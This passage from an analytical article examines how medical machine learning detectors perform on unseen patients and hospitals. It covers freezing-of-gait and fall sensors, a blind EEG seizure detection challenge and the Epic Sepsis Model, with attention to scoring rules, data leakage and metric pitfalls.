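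A bigger problem is that 0.9999 is far higher than the results other studies report. The laboratory data come from Daphnet, a public dataset used by 14 of the 60 studies in a 2026 review, *Freezing of Gait in Parkinson’s Disease*, so there are plenty of results to compare. Lopes and colleagues tested their model on Daphnet patients it had not seen and got an average sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 78%. (The 94.9% and 91.3% in their abstract are for a single patient, from a model trained on that same patient.) *SGC-RML* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.80 over six of the 10 people in Daphnet. Results on other laboratory data look similar. In 2020, *Using Wearable Sensors and Machine Learning to Automatically Detect Freezing of Gait* reported 84% sensitivity and 83% specificity for 71 people wearing three sensors each.

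The numbers don't fit the dataset either. According to Lopes and colleagues, only eight of the 10 Daphnet participants froze during the recordings. Someone who never froze can't have an F1 score close to 1, since there is no freezing to detect, yet Lin and Grewal averaged over all 10 people and got 0.9999. If 59.8% of their 14,958 windows contain freezing, and each window starts a second after the last, people froze for about 149 minutes. Over the 237 episodes in the dataset, that averages 38 seconds per episode, but the longest episode lasted only 40.5 seconds.

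One possible explanation is a mix-up of labels. The dataset's page, *Daphnet Freezing of Gait* (2013), lists three codes: 0 for time outside the experiment, such as when staff are fitting the sensors, 1 for the experiment without freezing, and 2 for freezing. If the software treated both 1 and 2 as freezing, the model learned to tell the experiment from the time around it. That would produce a high share of "freezing" and make every participant appear to freeze. This is a guess until someone checks the code, but the 0.9999 almost certainly does not measure how well the network detects freezing.

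### Were the other recordings made at home?

The windows in the second dataset start one second apart, so all 8,624 add up to 144 minutes. That is about four minutes for each of the 35 people, which is very little for a recording of daily life.

Lin and Grewal's reference for these data leads only to the home page of Figshare, a file-sharing site for researchers. Figshare does host a freezing dataset with 35 people, Boari (2021), *A public dataset of video, acceleration, angular velocity, and clinical scales*. Its participants turn on the spot for two minutes, first one way and then the other. According to the accompanying paper by De Souza, Miao and colleagues (2022), *A Public Data Set of Videos, Inertial Measurement Unit, and Clinical Scales*, the recordings were made at the University of São Paulo.

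The two descriptions match closely. Both include 35 people and one sensor that records acceleration and rotation 128 times a second. *ACESO* (2026), which uses the São Paulo data for a different detector, reports an average of 2.1 two-minute sessions per person, again about four minutes. De Souza and colleagues recorded 1,611 seconds of freezing in total, and Lin and Grewal's percentages imply about 1,540.

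Two details differ. De Souza and colleagues strapped the sensor to the shin, and specialists labelled freezing from video. Lin and Grewal describe a sensor on the lower back and experts who labelled freezing from the sensor data. Without a proper link, it remains an inference that the dataset is the same. But it seems much more likely that Lin and Grewal described it wrongly than that a second set of 35 people matches it this well by chance.

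If the inference is right, the study compares walking tasks in one laboratory with turning on the spot in another. It has no home recordings, so its 0.55 gives no information about homes. The 0.55 would still make sense as a result about turning. When Borzì and colleagues tested how well their model could tell freezing from other activities, the AUROC was 0.99 for walking and 0.85 for turning.

Models with similar AUROCs can have very different F1 scores, wherever the recordings were made. Lin and Grewal trained the network in several ways on the second dataset, and two of the resulting versions had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 but F1 scores of 0.37 and 0.55. The version with the lower F1 score used three separate corrections for the rarity of freezing, which together made it count a freezing window about 60 times as heavily as an ordinary one. It flagged nearly everything, with a sensitivity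 of 89% and a precision of 33%. Even the better version's F1 score ranged from 0.08 for one person to 0.98 for another.

### What happens when a model does move

Borzì and colleagues ran the test described in Lin and Grewal's title. They built a model on 11 people, made design choices using five others, and tested it on six more. They then ran it unchanged on recordings from two other research groups, after converting these to the same units and sampling rate. The AUROC fell from 0.91 on their own test patients to 0.81 and 0.80 on the two outside datasets.

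The F1 score didn't fall. It was 0.63 on their own patients, 0.63 on the first outside dataset and 0.74 on the second. Patients were frozen for 18%, 24% and 40% of the time in these three datasets, so the rising prevalence hid the loss in performance. Anyone who compared only F1 scores would conclude that the model worked at least as well on the outside patients as on those it was built for.

The model detected 88% to 95% of freezing episodes, often within a second or two of the start, but about 65% of the episodes it reported in its own test set were false, mostly when people were standing still or turning. Roughly a quarter of these false episodes were single windows that a simple rule could remove, though this would add some delay. All three datasets come from supervised tasks, so the results give a fair estimate of the drop in performance between laboratories but do not cover use at home.

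### Evidence from people's homes

Salomon and colleagues' contest offered $100,000 in prizes and drew 1,379 teams. The teams got recordings from a single sensor on the lower back, labelled by experts who had watched videos of the tests. All 128 people in the labelled data did tests designed to provoke freezing, and 57 of them did these tests in their own homes. Organisers scored the final entries on data from 14 people, which the teams couldn't see.

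The organisers then checked how well the five best models separated freezing from everything else. F1 scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, and precision from 0.74 to 0.84. These are good results for one sensor on the back, but the overall scores don't show how much performance varied by type of freezing. The winning model had an F1 of 0.81 for freezing during turns but 0.08 for freezing while walking forward, which was much rarer in the data.

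These figures are probably too high, for two reasons. The organisers chose each model's alert threshold using the test data, which gives the highest F1 the model could have reached. They also discovered afterwards that five of the 14 test patients had data in the training set. This is the same leakage problem as in the blood pressure studies, and it happened by accident even though the contest had a hidden test set. Removing those five patients changed many of the main measures by less than 5%, but left only nine. The main results also combine the home tests with the others, so they don't show whether the models did worse at home.

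The contest data also included a week of sensor recordings from the daily lives of 45 people who freeze and 19 who don't. Nobody filmed them, so there was no record of freezing to score the models against, although Lin and Grewal describe the contest as if teams had trained on such data. The organisers instead compared the two groups. A combination of three models found significantly more freezing among the people who freeze in nine of 16 daytime hours. The winning model alone found no significant difference in any daytime hour.

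The models also detected freezing in people who don't freeze. Agreement between daily readings was 0.95 for people who freeze and 0.90 for those who don't. The 0.90 must largely reflect repeated false alarms, perhaps from the same routines each day. Stable readings over a week are therefore weak evidence that the readings are correct.

In *Towards Context-Aware Clinical Motion Understanding in Daily Living at Home*, Stefanova, Lamsal and colleagues (2026) filmed people at home, which solves the labelling problem on a small scale. They visited 15 people who have freezing episodes every day and analysed data from 13. Each person walked through a doorway, did household tasks such as watering plants, and went to the spots in the home where they usually freeze, once with their medication and once without. Participants wore five motion sensors, camera glasses and a chest pack with a small computer,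 while four more cameras recorded them for an expert to label.

The best model had an AUROC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.42 on people whose data had not been used to train it. It caught 49% of the windows with freezing and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the rest. It made a decision every half-second, so an hour without freezing would contain about 500 wrongly flagged windows, though many of these would be consecutive. It wrongly flagged 11% of the windows in which people had stopped on purpose. A model that used only video from the glasses wrongly flagged 25% of those windows, although Stefanova and colleagues had hoped the video would help by showing, for example, that someone had stopped to wash a cup.

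The table sets the results on unseen people side by side.

| Study | Setting | People tested | Time or windows with freezing | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Grewal, Daphnet | Laboratory | 10 | 59.8% | 1.00 | 0.9999 |
| Lin and Grewal, second dataset | Probably laboratory turning | 25 | 17.9% | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Borzì and colleagues, own patients | Supervised tasks | 6 | 18% | 0.91 | 0.63 |
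| Borzì and colleagues, outside patients | Two other groups' tasks | 7 and 12 | 24% and 40% | 0.81 and 0.80 | 0.63 and 0.74 |
| Salomon and colleagues, winner | Provocation tests, partly at home | 14 | 14% | above 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Stefanova and colleagues | Set tasks at home | 13 | 7% | 0.83 | 0.42 |

I would not treat the difference between the bottom two rows as the effect of testing at home, because the studies differed in other ways. Freezing was half as common in the home study, half of the episodes there lasted less than a second, and the model was trained on 12 people at a time, compared with about 100 in the contest. The results do suggest that a detector that looks useful in a structured test isn't ready to buzz someone's ankle all day. To find out how much of the difference comes from the home itself, researchers would have to film the same people wearing the same sensor in both settings.

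### Simulated and real falls

Developers train freezing detectors on real freezing, but real falls are rare, so they have often trained fall detectors on volunteers, usually young and healthy, who deliberately fall onto a mattress. These volunteers know the fall is coming, whereas an older person who trips may grab a table, slide down a wall or land on a chair, which produces a different sensor signal.

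*Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 published algorithms on recordings of 29 real falls by people at high risk. Average sensitivity was 57%, and the best algorithm reached 83%, well below what the same kind of algorithm achieves on simulated falls. Over one day of recordings from three people, the algorithms gave between 3 and 85 false alarms.

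Later work has improved on this by training on real falls. Palmerini and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, used 143 of them, and their best model detected more than 80% with 0.56 false alarms an hour. For someone who wears the sensor around the clock, that is about 13 false alarms a day, or roughly 400 for each real fall if the person falls once a month.

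## Seizure detection from brain recordings: 28 algorithms on unseen patients

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, usually 19 or more. Most epileptic seizures change the recording, often by producing a strong rhythm that builds over several seconds. Some patients spend days in a hospital's epilepsy monitoring unit with an EEG and a video camera running, and a specialist looks through the whole recording for seizures. Software that marks seizures could save the specialist much of that work, or alert a nurse while a seizure is still going on.

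In 2025, researchers tested 28 seizure detection algorithms on recordings of 398 seizures that their developers had never seen. The best algorithm had an F1 score of 32%. This test was much larger than the earlier outside test of 13 fall detectors, which included only 29 falls.

### How to count a seizure

Seizures take up little time even in people who have many of them. In SeizeIT1, which contains 175 days of recordings from 42 patients in Belgium, they account for 0.08% of the time, according to Sverrisson and Guðmundsson's *LookAroundNet* (2026). Software that never reported a seizure would therefore be right 99.9% of the time. It's also hard to mark where a seizure begins and ends, because the EEG can change gradually and muscle activity can hide the change. *Automatic Computer-Based Detection of Epileptic Seizures* reports that experts mostly agree, but less so when seizures are very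 short, very long or very frequent.

In *SzCORE*, Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024) proposed common scoring rules to make results comparable. The rules leave out accuracy and specificity and count whole seizures, because doctors want to know how many seizures the software missed and how many false alarms it raised.

If the experts mark a seizure from 14:00:00 to 14:01:00, the rules extend it by 30 seconds at the start and 60 seconds at the end, and count any alert that overlaps the extended period as a correct detection. A one-second alert at 13:59:40 is therefore correct, although the seizure hasn't started. An alert at 14:05 is a false detection. The rules also merge alerts less than 90 seconds apart into one event and split events longer than five minutes into five-minute pieces. Seizures rarely last that long, and without the splitting rule an alarm that never stopped would count as one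 event.

These rules suit a specialist who reviews a recording afterwards and only needs to know where to look. They are too generous for an alarm meant to bring someone to the bedside, because an alert 50 seconds after the seizure ends still counts. Dan and colleagues call their numbers "somewhat arbitrary" and expect some users to change them.

The software then calculates each measure for each patient and averages the results across patients. If an algorithm detects all 20 of one patient's seizures but misses another patient's only seizure, its average sensitivity is 50%. Pooling all 21 seizures would give 95%. The average is the better guide to how the algorithm will do for the next patient, but it gives a lot of weight to patients with one or two seizures.

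Whether scores are averaged over patients or calculated from pooled seizures can matter as much as the algorithm. On the public test set from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, the detector EventNet has an F1 of 59% in the SzCORE benchmark, which averages over patients. Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, pooled the seizures and got 71% for EventNet on the same test set. The averaging probably explains much of the difference, though they may also have prepared the recordings differently.

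### Twenty-eight algorithms on one hospital's recordings

Jonathan Dan's group at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, used these rules in a competition described in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2026). Teams could train on any data. They submitted finished algorithms as sealed software packages, and the organisers ran them on recordings that the teams couldn't access. No team could adjust its software after seeing its results.

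The recordings covered 4,360 hours from 65 patients aged 5 to 66 at the Filadelfia epilepsy centre in Dianalund, Denmark. Three specialists labelled the seizures independently, then discussed any disagreements until they agreed. Of 30 submissions, 28 ran successfully. These 28 represented 20 different designs, because some teams sent two or three versions.

SeizureTransformer, a neural network that reads the EEG one minute at a time, won the challenge. On average it detected 37% of a patient's seizures with a precision of 29%, and it raised 1.34 false detections a day. Published sensitivities are much higher. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, a trial protocol, cites a median sensitivity of 81.4% for EEG algorithms with 0.3 false detections an hour, or about seven a day. S4Seizure v1, the challenge entry that raised seven false detections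 a day, detected 49% of seizures.

S4Seizure's team submitted three versions with different alert thresholds. They detected 30%, 49% and 56% of seizures, with 2, 7 and 13 false detections a day. The organisers ranked by F1, which put the version with the fewest false detections first of the three, at 34% compared with 30% and 24%. A ward where a nurse can check on a patient in a minute might well prefer the version that detected 56% of seizures. The winning team, Wu, Zhao and Yener (2025), also chose a cautious threshold. They explain in *SeizureTransformer* that they required a probability of 80% before the software reported a seizure, which lowered sensitivity but gave them the best precision in the competition.

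At the other extreme, an entry called STORM detected 99% of seizures and raised 290 false detections a day. An alarm that never stopped would produce almost exactly this result, because the scoring rules would cut it into five-minute blocks, and a day has 288 of them. (The hospital's recordings come in files of about an hour, and leftover pieces at the ends of files may account for the small excess.) STORM could also have got this result with a one-second alert every 80 seconds, which the rules would merge into the same continuous alarm. Its precision was 1% and its F1 2%, which is what a permanent alarm would get with about two seizures per patient per day. Another entry, NE Illusion 1 v2, detected nothing and raised no false alarms.

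### Why the winning score fell from 43% to 32%

A few weeks after the competition, Wu and colleagues reported their winning F1 as 43%, and an earlier version of Dan and colleagues' paper gives the same figure. The version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 gives 32%. Precision fell from 45% to 29%, but sensitivity stayed at 37% and false detections stayed at about one a day. The algorithm's output therefore seems to be the same, and most of the difference must come from the scoring.

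The ICML version states that if an algorithm detects nothing in a patient, its precision for that patient counts as zero. The earlier scoring probably left such patients out of the average. That would mainly have helped algorithms that rarely alert, which are the ones whose scores fell.

| Algorithm | Developers' own F1 | Blind F1, earlier version | Blind F1, ICML version | Sensitivity | False detections a day |
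|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 68% | 43% | 32% | 37% | 1.3 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 68% | 31% | 30% | 58% | 14 |
| zhu-transformer | 11–51% | 20% | 19% | 46% | 24 |
| EventNet | 22–52% | 14% | 14% | 60% | 20 |
| Channel-adaptive | 78% | 14% | 7% | 6% | 1 |
| Gradient Boost v2 | 72% | 7% | 7% | 15% | 6 |
| EEGWaveNet | 2–31% | 2% | 2% | 92% | 237 |

The organisers also ran the algorithms with public code on the Belgian SeizeIT1 recordings, and the results show the same pattern. There the winner's F1 dropped from 45.5% to 36%, while EventNet's, which alerts about 20 times a day, stayed at 22%. The explanation doesn't fully fit, because leaving out the same patients should change precision and F1 by the same proportion, but the winner kept 64% of its precision and 74% of its F1. Something else may have changed too.

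The new rule is better because every patient in the Danish data had at least one seizure. An algorithm that reports no seizures for a patient has therefore failed, and dropping that patient hides the failure, just as dropping unusable recordings does. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which tests language models on EEG tasks with similar scoring rules, also gives an F1 of zero to a model that never detects a seizure.

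### Patients for whom nothing worked

For 15 of the 65 patients, each of the top five algorithms had an F1 of zero, meaning that none of them caught any of these patients' seizures. One of the five, DeepSOZ-HEM, missed them all despite averaging 14 false detections a day. The winner's average F1 was about 42% across the other 50 patients. From its overall average of 32%, a doctor might wrongly expect it to catch a few seizures in every patient. The algorithms tended to miss shorter seizures, which may partly explain the zero scores.

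Dan and colleagues also ranked the algorithms within each patient and averaged the ranks. By this measure the winner came ninth, and HySEIZa v1, which detected 60% of seizures with 13 false detections a day, came first. They took this to suggest that HySEIZa v1 is more stable across patients. It may be, but average rank has its own bias toward algorithms that alert all the time. Such an algorithm gets an F1 slightly above zero in nearly every patient, so it beats any algorithm that detected none of that patient's seizures. SeizFormer, with 83 false detections a day and an F1 of 4%, ranked just ahead of the winner. Even STORM ranked ahead of SeizUnet, which had four false detections a day and an F1 of 11%.

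The statistics don't settle the order either. In pairwise tests against HySEIZa v1, seven other submissions, including the winner, showed no significant difference.

### The developers' figures against the blind results

Most of the developers' own F1 scores were far higher than the blind ones, and the highest of their scores were the least reliable. In the earlier version, ConvNet's blind score was 2%, compared with the 80% to 90% its developers reported. NE Illusion scored at most 3% compared with a reported 82%, and the Random Forest 6% compared with 80%. STORM fell from 76% to 2%, a drop so large that something in the new recordings, such as their scale or filtering, may have broken it.

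Part of the gap comes from differences between the datasets, though overfitting of the kind that inflated the blood pressure results may also contribute. Dan and colleagues note that developers used different validation sets, often held back from their own training data. Seizures are also much more frequent in some of these sets. The Temple test set has 469 seizures in 128 hours, about one every 16 minutes, whereas the Danish patients had one every 11 hours. Precision should therefore be lower on the Danish data even if an algorithm works equally well there.

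Mohammadi and Zarei measured the winning algorithm's precision on both sets. On the Temple recordings, it was 69%, with 16.7 false detections a day. On the Danish recordings, it was 29%, with 1.34 a day. The software raised false alarms about a twelfth as often in Denmark, but its precision was much lower because there were so few seizures to detect.

Sensitivity doesn't depend on how rare seizures are, so its decline is better evidence of a real loss. Wu and colleagues reported 71% on the Temple test set, using the organisers' scoring tools. Mohammadi and Zarei ran the released software on the same test set and got 57%, as did the SzCORE benchmark. Sensitivity on the Danish patients was 37%. Cohort shift can't explain the drop from 71% to 57%, because the patients were the same, but a different threshold might. Cohort shift probably explains much of the drop from 57% to 37%. Wu and colleagues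 point out that the Danish patients were of all ages and wore portable recorders that let them walk around the building.

Some teams reported a range instead of a single F1, presumably because they tested on more than one dataset. The bottom of the range was much closer to the blind result than the top. For example, the zhu-transformer's developers reported 11% to 51%, and it scored 19% on the blind test.

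A developer who can't get private hospital data could at least choose a public dataset that resembles the intended use. Dan and colleagues compared the algorithms' rankings on other datasets with their ranking on the Danish recordings, using a scale where 1 is a perfect match. SeizeIT1, which also consists of continuous recordings, scored 0.82. The Temple data, which contain mostly selected stretches with seizures, scored 0.54. Fifteen of the 20 designs had used the Temple data for training.

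### How far the Danish results carry

All the blind recordings came from one hospital with one make of recorder, and Dan and colleagues had written in 2024 that the best evidence would come from many centres. The match with SeizeIT1, a dataset from another country, is somewhat reassuring. But the comparison covers only 13 algorithms, and Mohammadi and Zarei report that the dataset is no longer shared, so the check is hard for others to repeat.

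The choice of patients is a bigger limitation for using the software on a ward. The Danish centre included only people who had at least one seizure visible on the EEG during their stay. Many patients under observation have none, and every alert they get is false, so precision across a whole ward would be lower than 29%. The sensitivity figure also excludes seizures that don't show up on a scalp EEG.

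Dan and colleagues also conclude that their best algorithm surpassed earlier methods, including commercial systems. This claim is weaker than the rest of the paper. They put the sensitivity of commercial products at 68% to 81%, about twice the winner's, with more false detections, but these figures come from other recordings. The winner's own F1 was 64% on the Temple data and 45.5% on SeizeIT1 under the earlier scoring, so a comparison across datasets can't show which product is better. Running the commercial software on the Danish recordings would show this, and the organisers have already built the means to do so.

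### What an outside test adds

A developer's held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, with seizures labelled by the same people. The developer also chooses the scoring rules and the threshold, and can rerun the test after a disappointing result. An outside test removes these advantages. It also shows whether the software works on another organisation's computers, and two of the 30 submissions did not.

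An outsider who rebuilds an algorithm from its published description can't be sure of having built it correctly. *Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE* reports an attempt to rebuild three published algorithms. The rebuilt versions detected over 90% of seizures, but their precision was only 10% to 40%, and the results differed markedly from the published ones. In the challenge, the teams supplied their own finished software, which largely avoids this problem, though a formatting error could still ruin a good model's score.

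Outsiders can also run tests that developers seldom do. Mohammadi and Zarei tested four detectors, including the challenge winner, on recordings that weren't in their training data and added realistic faults to those recordings. Simulated noise from poor electrode contact reduced one detector's sensitivity from 57% to 6%. In some other conditions, detections came up to 62 seconds later than on clean recordings. Mohammadi and Zarei also randomly switched off parts of each detector's network and measured how consistent its answers were. As noise made the detectors stop reporting seizures, their answers became more consistent, so a hospital couldn't rely on this measure as a warning that the software had stopped working.

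The challenge has become a permanent benchmark. Anyone can submit a packaged algorithm through EPFL's *SzCORE*, a public software repository, and the platform runs and scores it automatically. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson's LookAroundNet, a newer system, uses the same scoring rules, but its developers ran the tests themselves and did not use the Danish recordings. Three versions of the model combined had an F1 of 78% on the Temple data and 47% on SeizeIT1. The developers compare the 47% with the challenge winner's 45.5%, which comes from the more lenient scoring, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

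The most useful result came from 132 days of home recordings of 49 patients, on which the combined model detected 38% of seizures, with 2.5 false detections a day and an F1 of 31%. The training data included the same company's home recordings of other patients, so this was still an internal test. A few recordings with loose electrodes or similar faults produced a large share of the false detections. Some of the other false detections turned out to be real seizures that the experts had missed when labelling the data.

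## Sepsis alerts across hospitals: the Epic Sepsis Model and its successor

Hundreds of American hospitals have installed the Epic Sepsis Model since 2018, and researchers have tested it in many of them. Their results differ widely, and only part of the variation comes from the software. The rest comes from differences in the patients, in how researchers count alerts and in how they define sepsis.

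Sepsis is hard to recognise early because its signs have many other causes. When a patient with pneumonia becomes confused, or someone's kidneys start to fail after an operation, staff must work out whether an infection is responsible. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* cites an average 30-day sepsis mortality of 24.4%. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want software that continuously monitors every patient's record.

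Both versions of Epic's model update each patient's score every 15 minutes. Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each value from the patient's record by a fixed weight, which is the same at every hospital, and adds up the results. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, and hospitals can tune it locally.

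### Version 1: from 0.83 to 0.63

Epic built version 1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, a University of Michigan team published a test on 38,455 stays, 7% of them involving sepsis, at its own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its PPV was 12%.

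In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. He says Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

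Version 1 used antibiotics as an input (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*), so when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score. If a test counts scores from around that time, the model seems to detect a case the doctor had already found. The Michigan team therefore removed scores from after clinicians had intervened. It also used a definition of sepsis closer to the government's. Singh thinks Epic's definition of sepsis is not the one that matters to patients, but doesn't think the company's analysis was wrong.

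Michigan researchers studied the problem again using the records of 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Version 1's overall AUROC was 0.62. It fell to 0.47 when the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment began, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). An AUROC of 0.47 means that patients with sepsis tended to score slightly lower than the others.

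Epic disputed the 2021 study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. The threshold objection is fair for the number of alerts, but not for the AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed in the study.

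Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom staff might otherwise have missed. The model flagged 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to review about 38 flagged stays for each of these patients.

Other hospitals also got poor results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in two county emergency departments in Houston and found a sensitivity of 14.7%, a PPV of 7.6% and a median lead time of zero minutes. The study covered in TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* compared version 1 with simple scores that staff can calculate from vital signs and a few blood tests. The model was more accurate at high thresholds, but it missed more cases and alerted later.

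The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients within the same hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted version 1's alerts in the weeks around each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the rise came from cancelled routine surgery, which left a sicker group of patients. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not check how many of the extra alerts were correct. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

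### The pooled figure and Epic's reply

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65, below the uncertainty range Epic had given for its own estimate.

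An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of these studies had tested first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). The spokesperson also said that hospitals can tune the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that researchers had since tested it independently at four health systems.

The reply is right about version 2, which has done better than version 1 in every direct comparison so far. However, Wong, Currey and colleagues report that, by Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2. The 0.65 applies to the software that hospitals on version 1 were still running.

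### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic cites an independent study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, which covered 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each site tuned version 2 on its own past patients, switched it on, and collected data from then on. Version 1 kept running in the background, hidden from staff, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients.

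The table gives the results for version 2. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed. Because they fixed this figure, the differences between sites appear in the other rows.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
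| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis rate among analysed encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median scores per encounter | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| AUROC per score, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% at the same four sites. Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold. Its results also agree with the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported, whereas the Michigan test of version 1 did not match Epic's figures for that version.

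A high AUROC did not guarantee the most reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and specificity, but its PPV was 20%, compared with 26% in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Copying an alert threshold from another hospital can lead to missed cases. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have had fewer alerts but missed far more than 40% of its cases. The thresholds differed even though every site had tuned the model, so tuning doesn't put the scores on a common scale.

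The model's scores triggered real alerts during the study, which could have made the model look more accurate. The study used Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research, which counts a patient as a case only if staff took a culture (a sample tested for infection) and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt staff to do both, which could turn a doubtful patient into a confirmed case. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites and that staff were already used to alerts from version 1. This makes a large effect unlikely, though a silent trial would have ruled it out.

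The model usually crossed the threshold a few hours before sepsis began. The median lead time was 1.9 hours at Emory and 7.3 hours at Michigan. The paper's figure for Oregon, 10.3 hours, is doubtful because elsewhere the same number appears to be the time from arrival to sepsis.

### Why the same model does better at some hospitals

Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at finding infections that patients already have when they arrive than ones they develop in hospital. In the emergency department, 72% of sepsis cases at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth began, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. The Michigan and Oregon hospitals are also referral centres that take complicated patients.

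An earlier study of version 1, covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, fits this explanation. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at the hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In a ward of very sick people, many patients without sepsis also have a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests.

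Another part of the difference may come from which patients are in the data. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and almost none of those patients had sepsis.

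Such patients can raise the AUROC a lot. Suppose a typical sepsis patient scores higher than 95% of the people who go home and 75% of the other people in hospital beds. If 70% of the patients without sepsis go home, the overall AUROC is:

$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.75 = 0.89$$

The 95% is invented, but the example shows how a model can reach an AUROC of 0.89 while separating admitted patients much less well. If a hospital admitted more of its emergency patients, the AUROC would fall without any change in the software.

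The median stay at Emory and MetroHealth was 0.2 days, or about five hours, compared with 0.9 days at Michigan and 1.25 in Oregon. Many of the Emory and MetroHealth patients must have gone home from the emergency department, which probably helped raise their AUROCs to 0.90 and 0.92. Wong and colleagues didn't report separate results for emergency departments, wards and intensive care, so the size of this effect is unknown.

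Dutta and colleagues tested how well each score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The AUROC also varied with age. At three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, Tuttle and colleagues found that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.87 among patients under 70 and 0.75 among older ones. Among the older patients without sepsis, 32% got a false alert.

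### The cases missing from the 60%

Version 2 needs a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, to produce a reliable score early in a visit. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the result isn't in yet. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded every patient who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. That removed 9.8% of the sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

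Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases left after the exclusion. If these are 69.9% of the total, there were about 1,924 cases to begin with, of which the researchers excluded about 579. The model detected 60% of the remaining 1,345, or 807. As a share of all the cases, that is:

$$\frac{807}{1{,}924} = 0.60 \times 0.699 \approx 42\%$$

The same calculation gives 48% for MetroHealth, 51% for Oregon and 54% for Emory.

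The 42% figure treats every excluded case as one the model missed. That is reasonable if a hospital wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will get a warning in time, since Epic tells hospitals not to use the scores these patients had. But patients who meet the criteria within an hour of arrival may look so ill that staff don't need an alert, so a hospital that mainly wants help with less obvious cases could reasonably use the 60% figure. The true share may also be slightly lower than 42%, because the study separately excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model had produced any score.

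The exclusion rate partly depends on how quickly a hospital can draw blood and run the test. A faster laboratory would improve the model's coverage without retraining.

### Counting patients and counting scores

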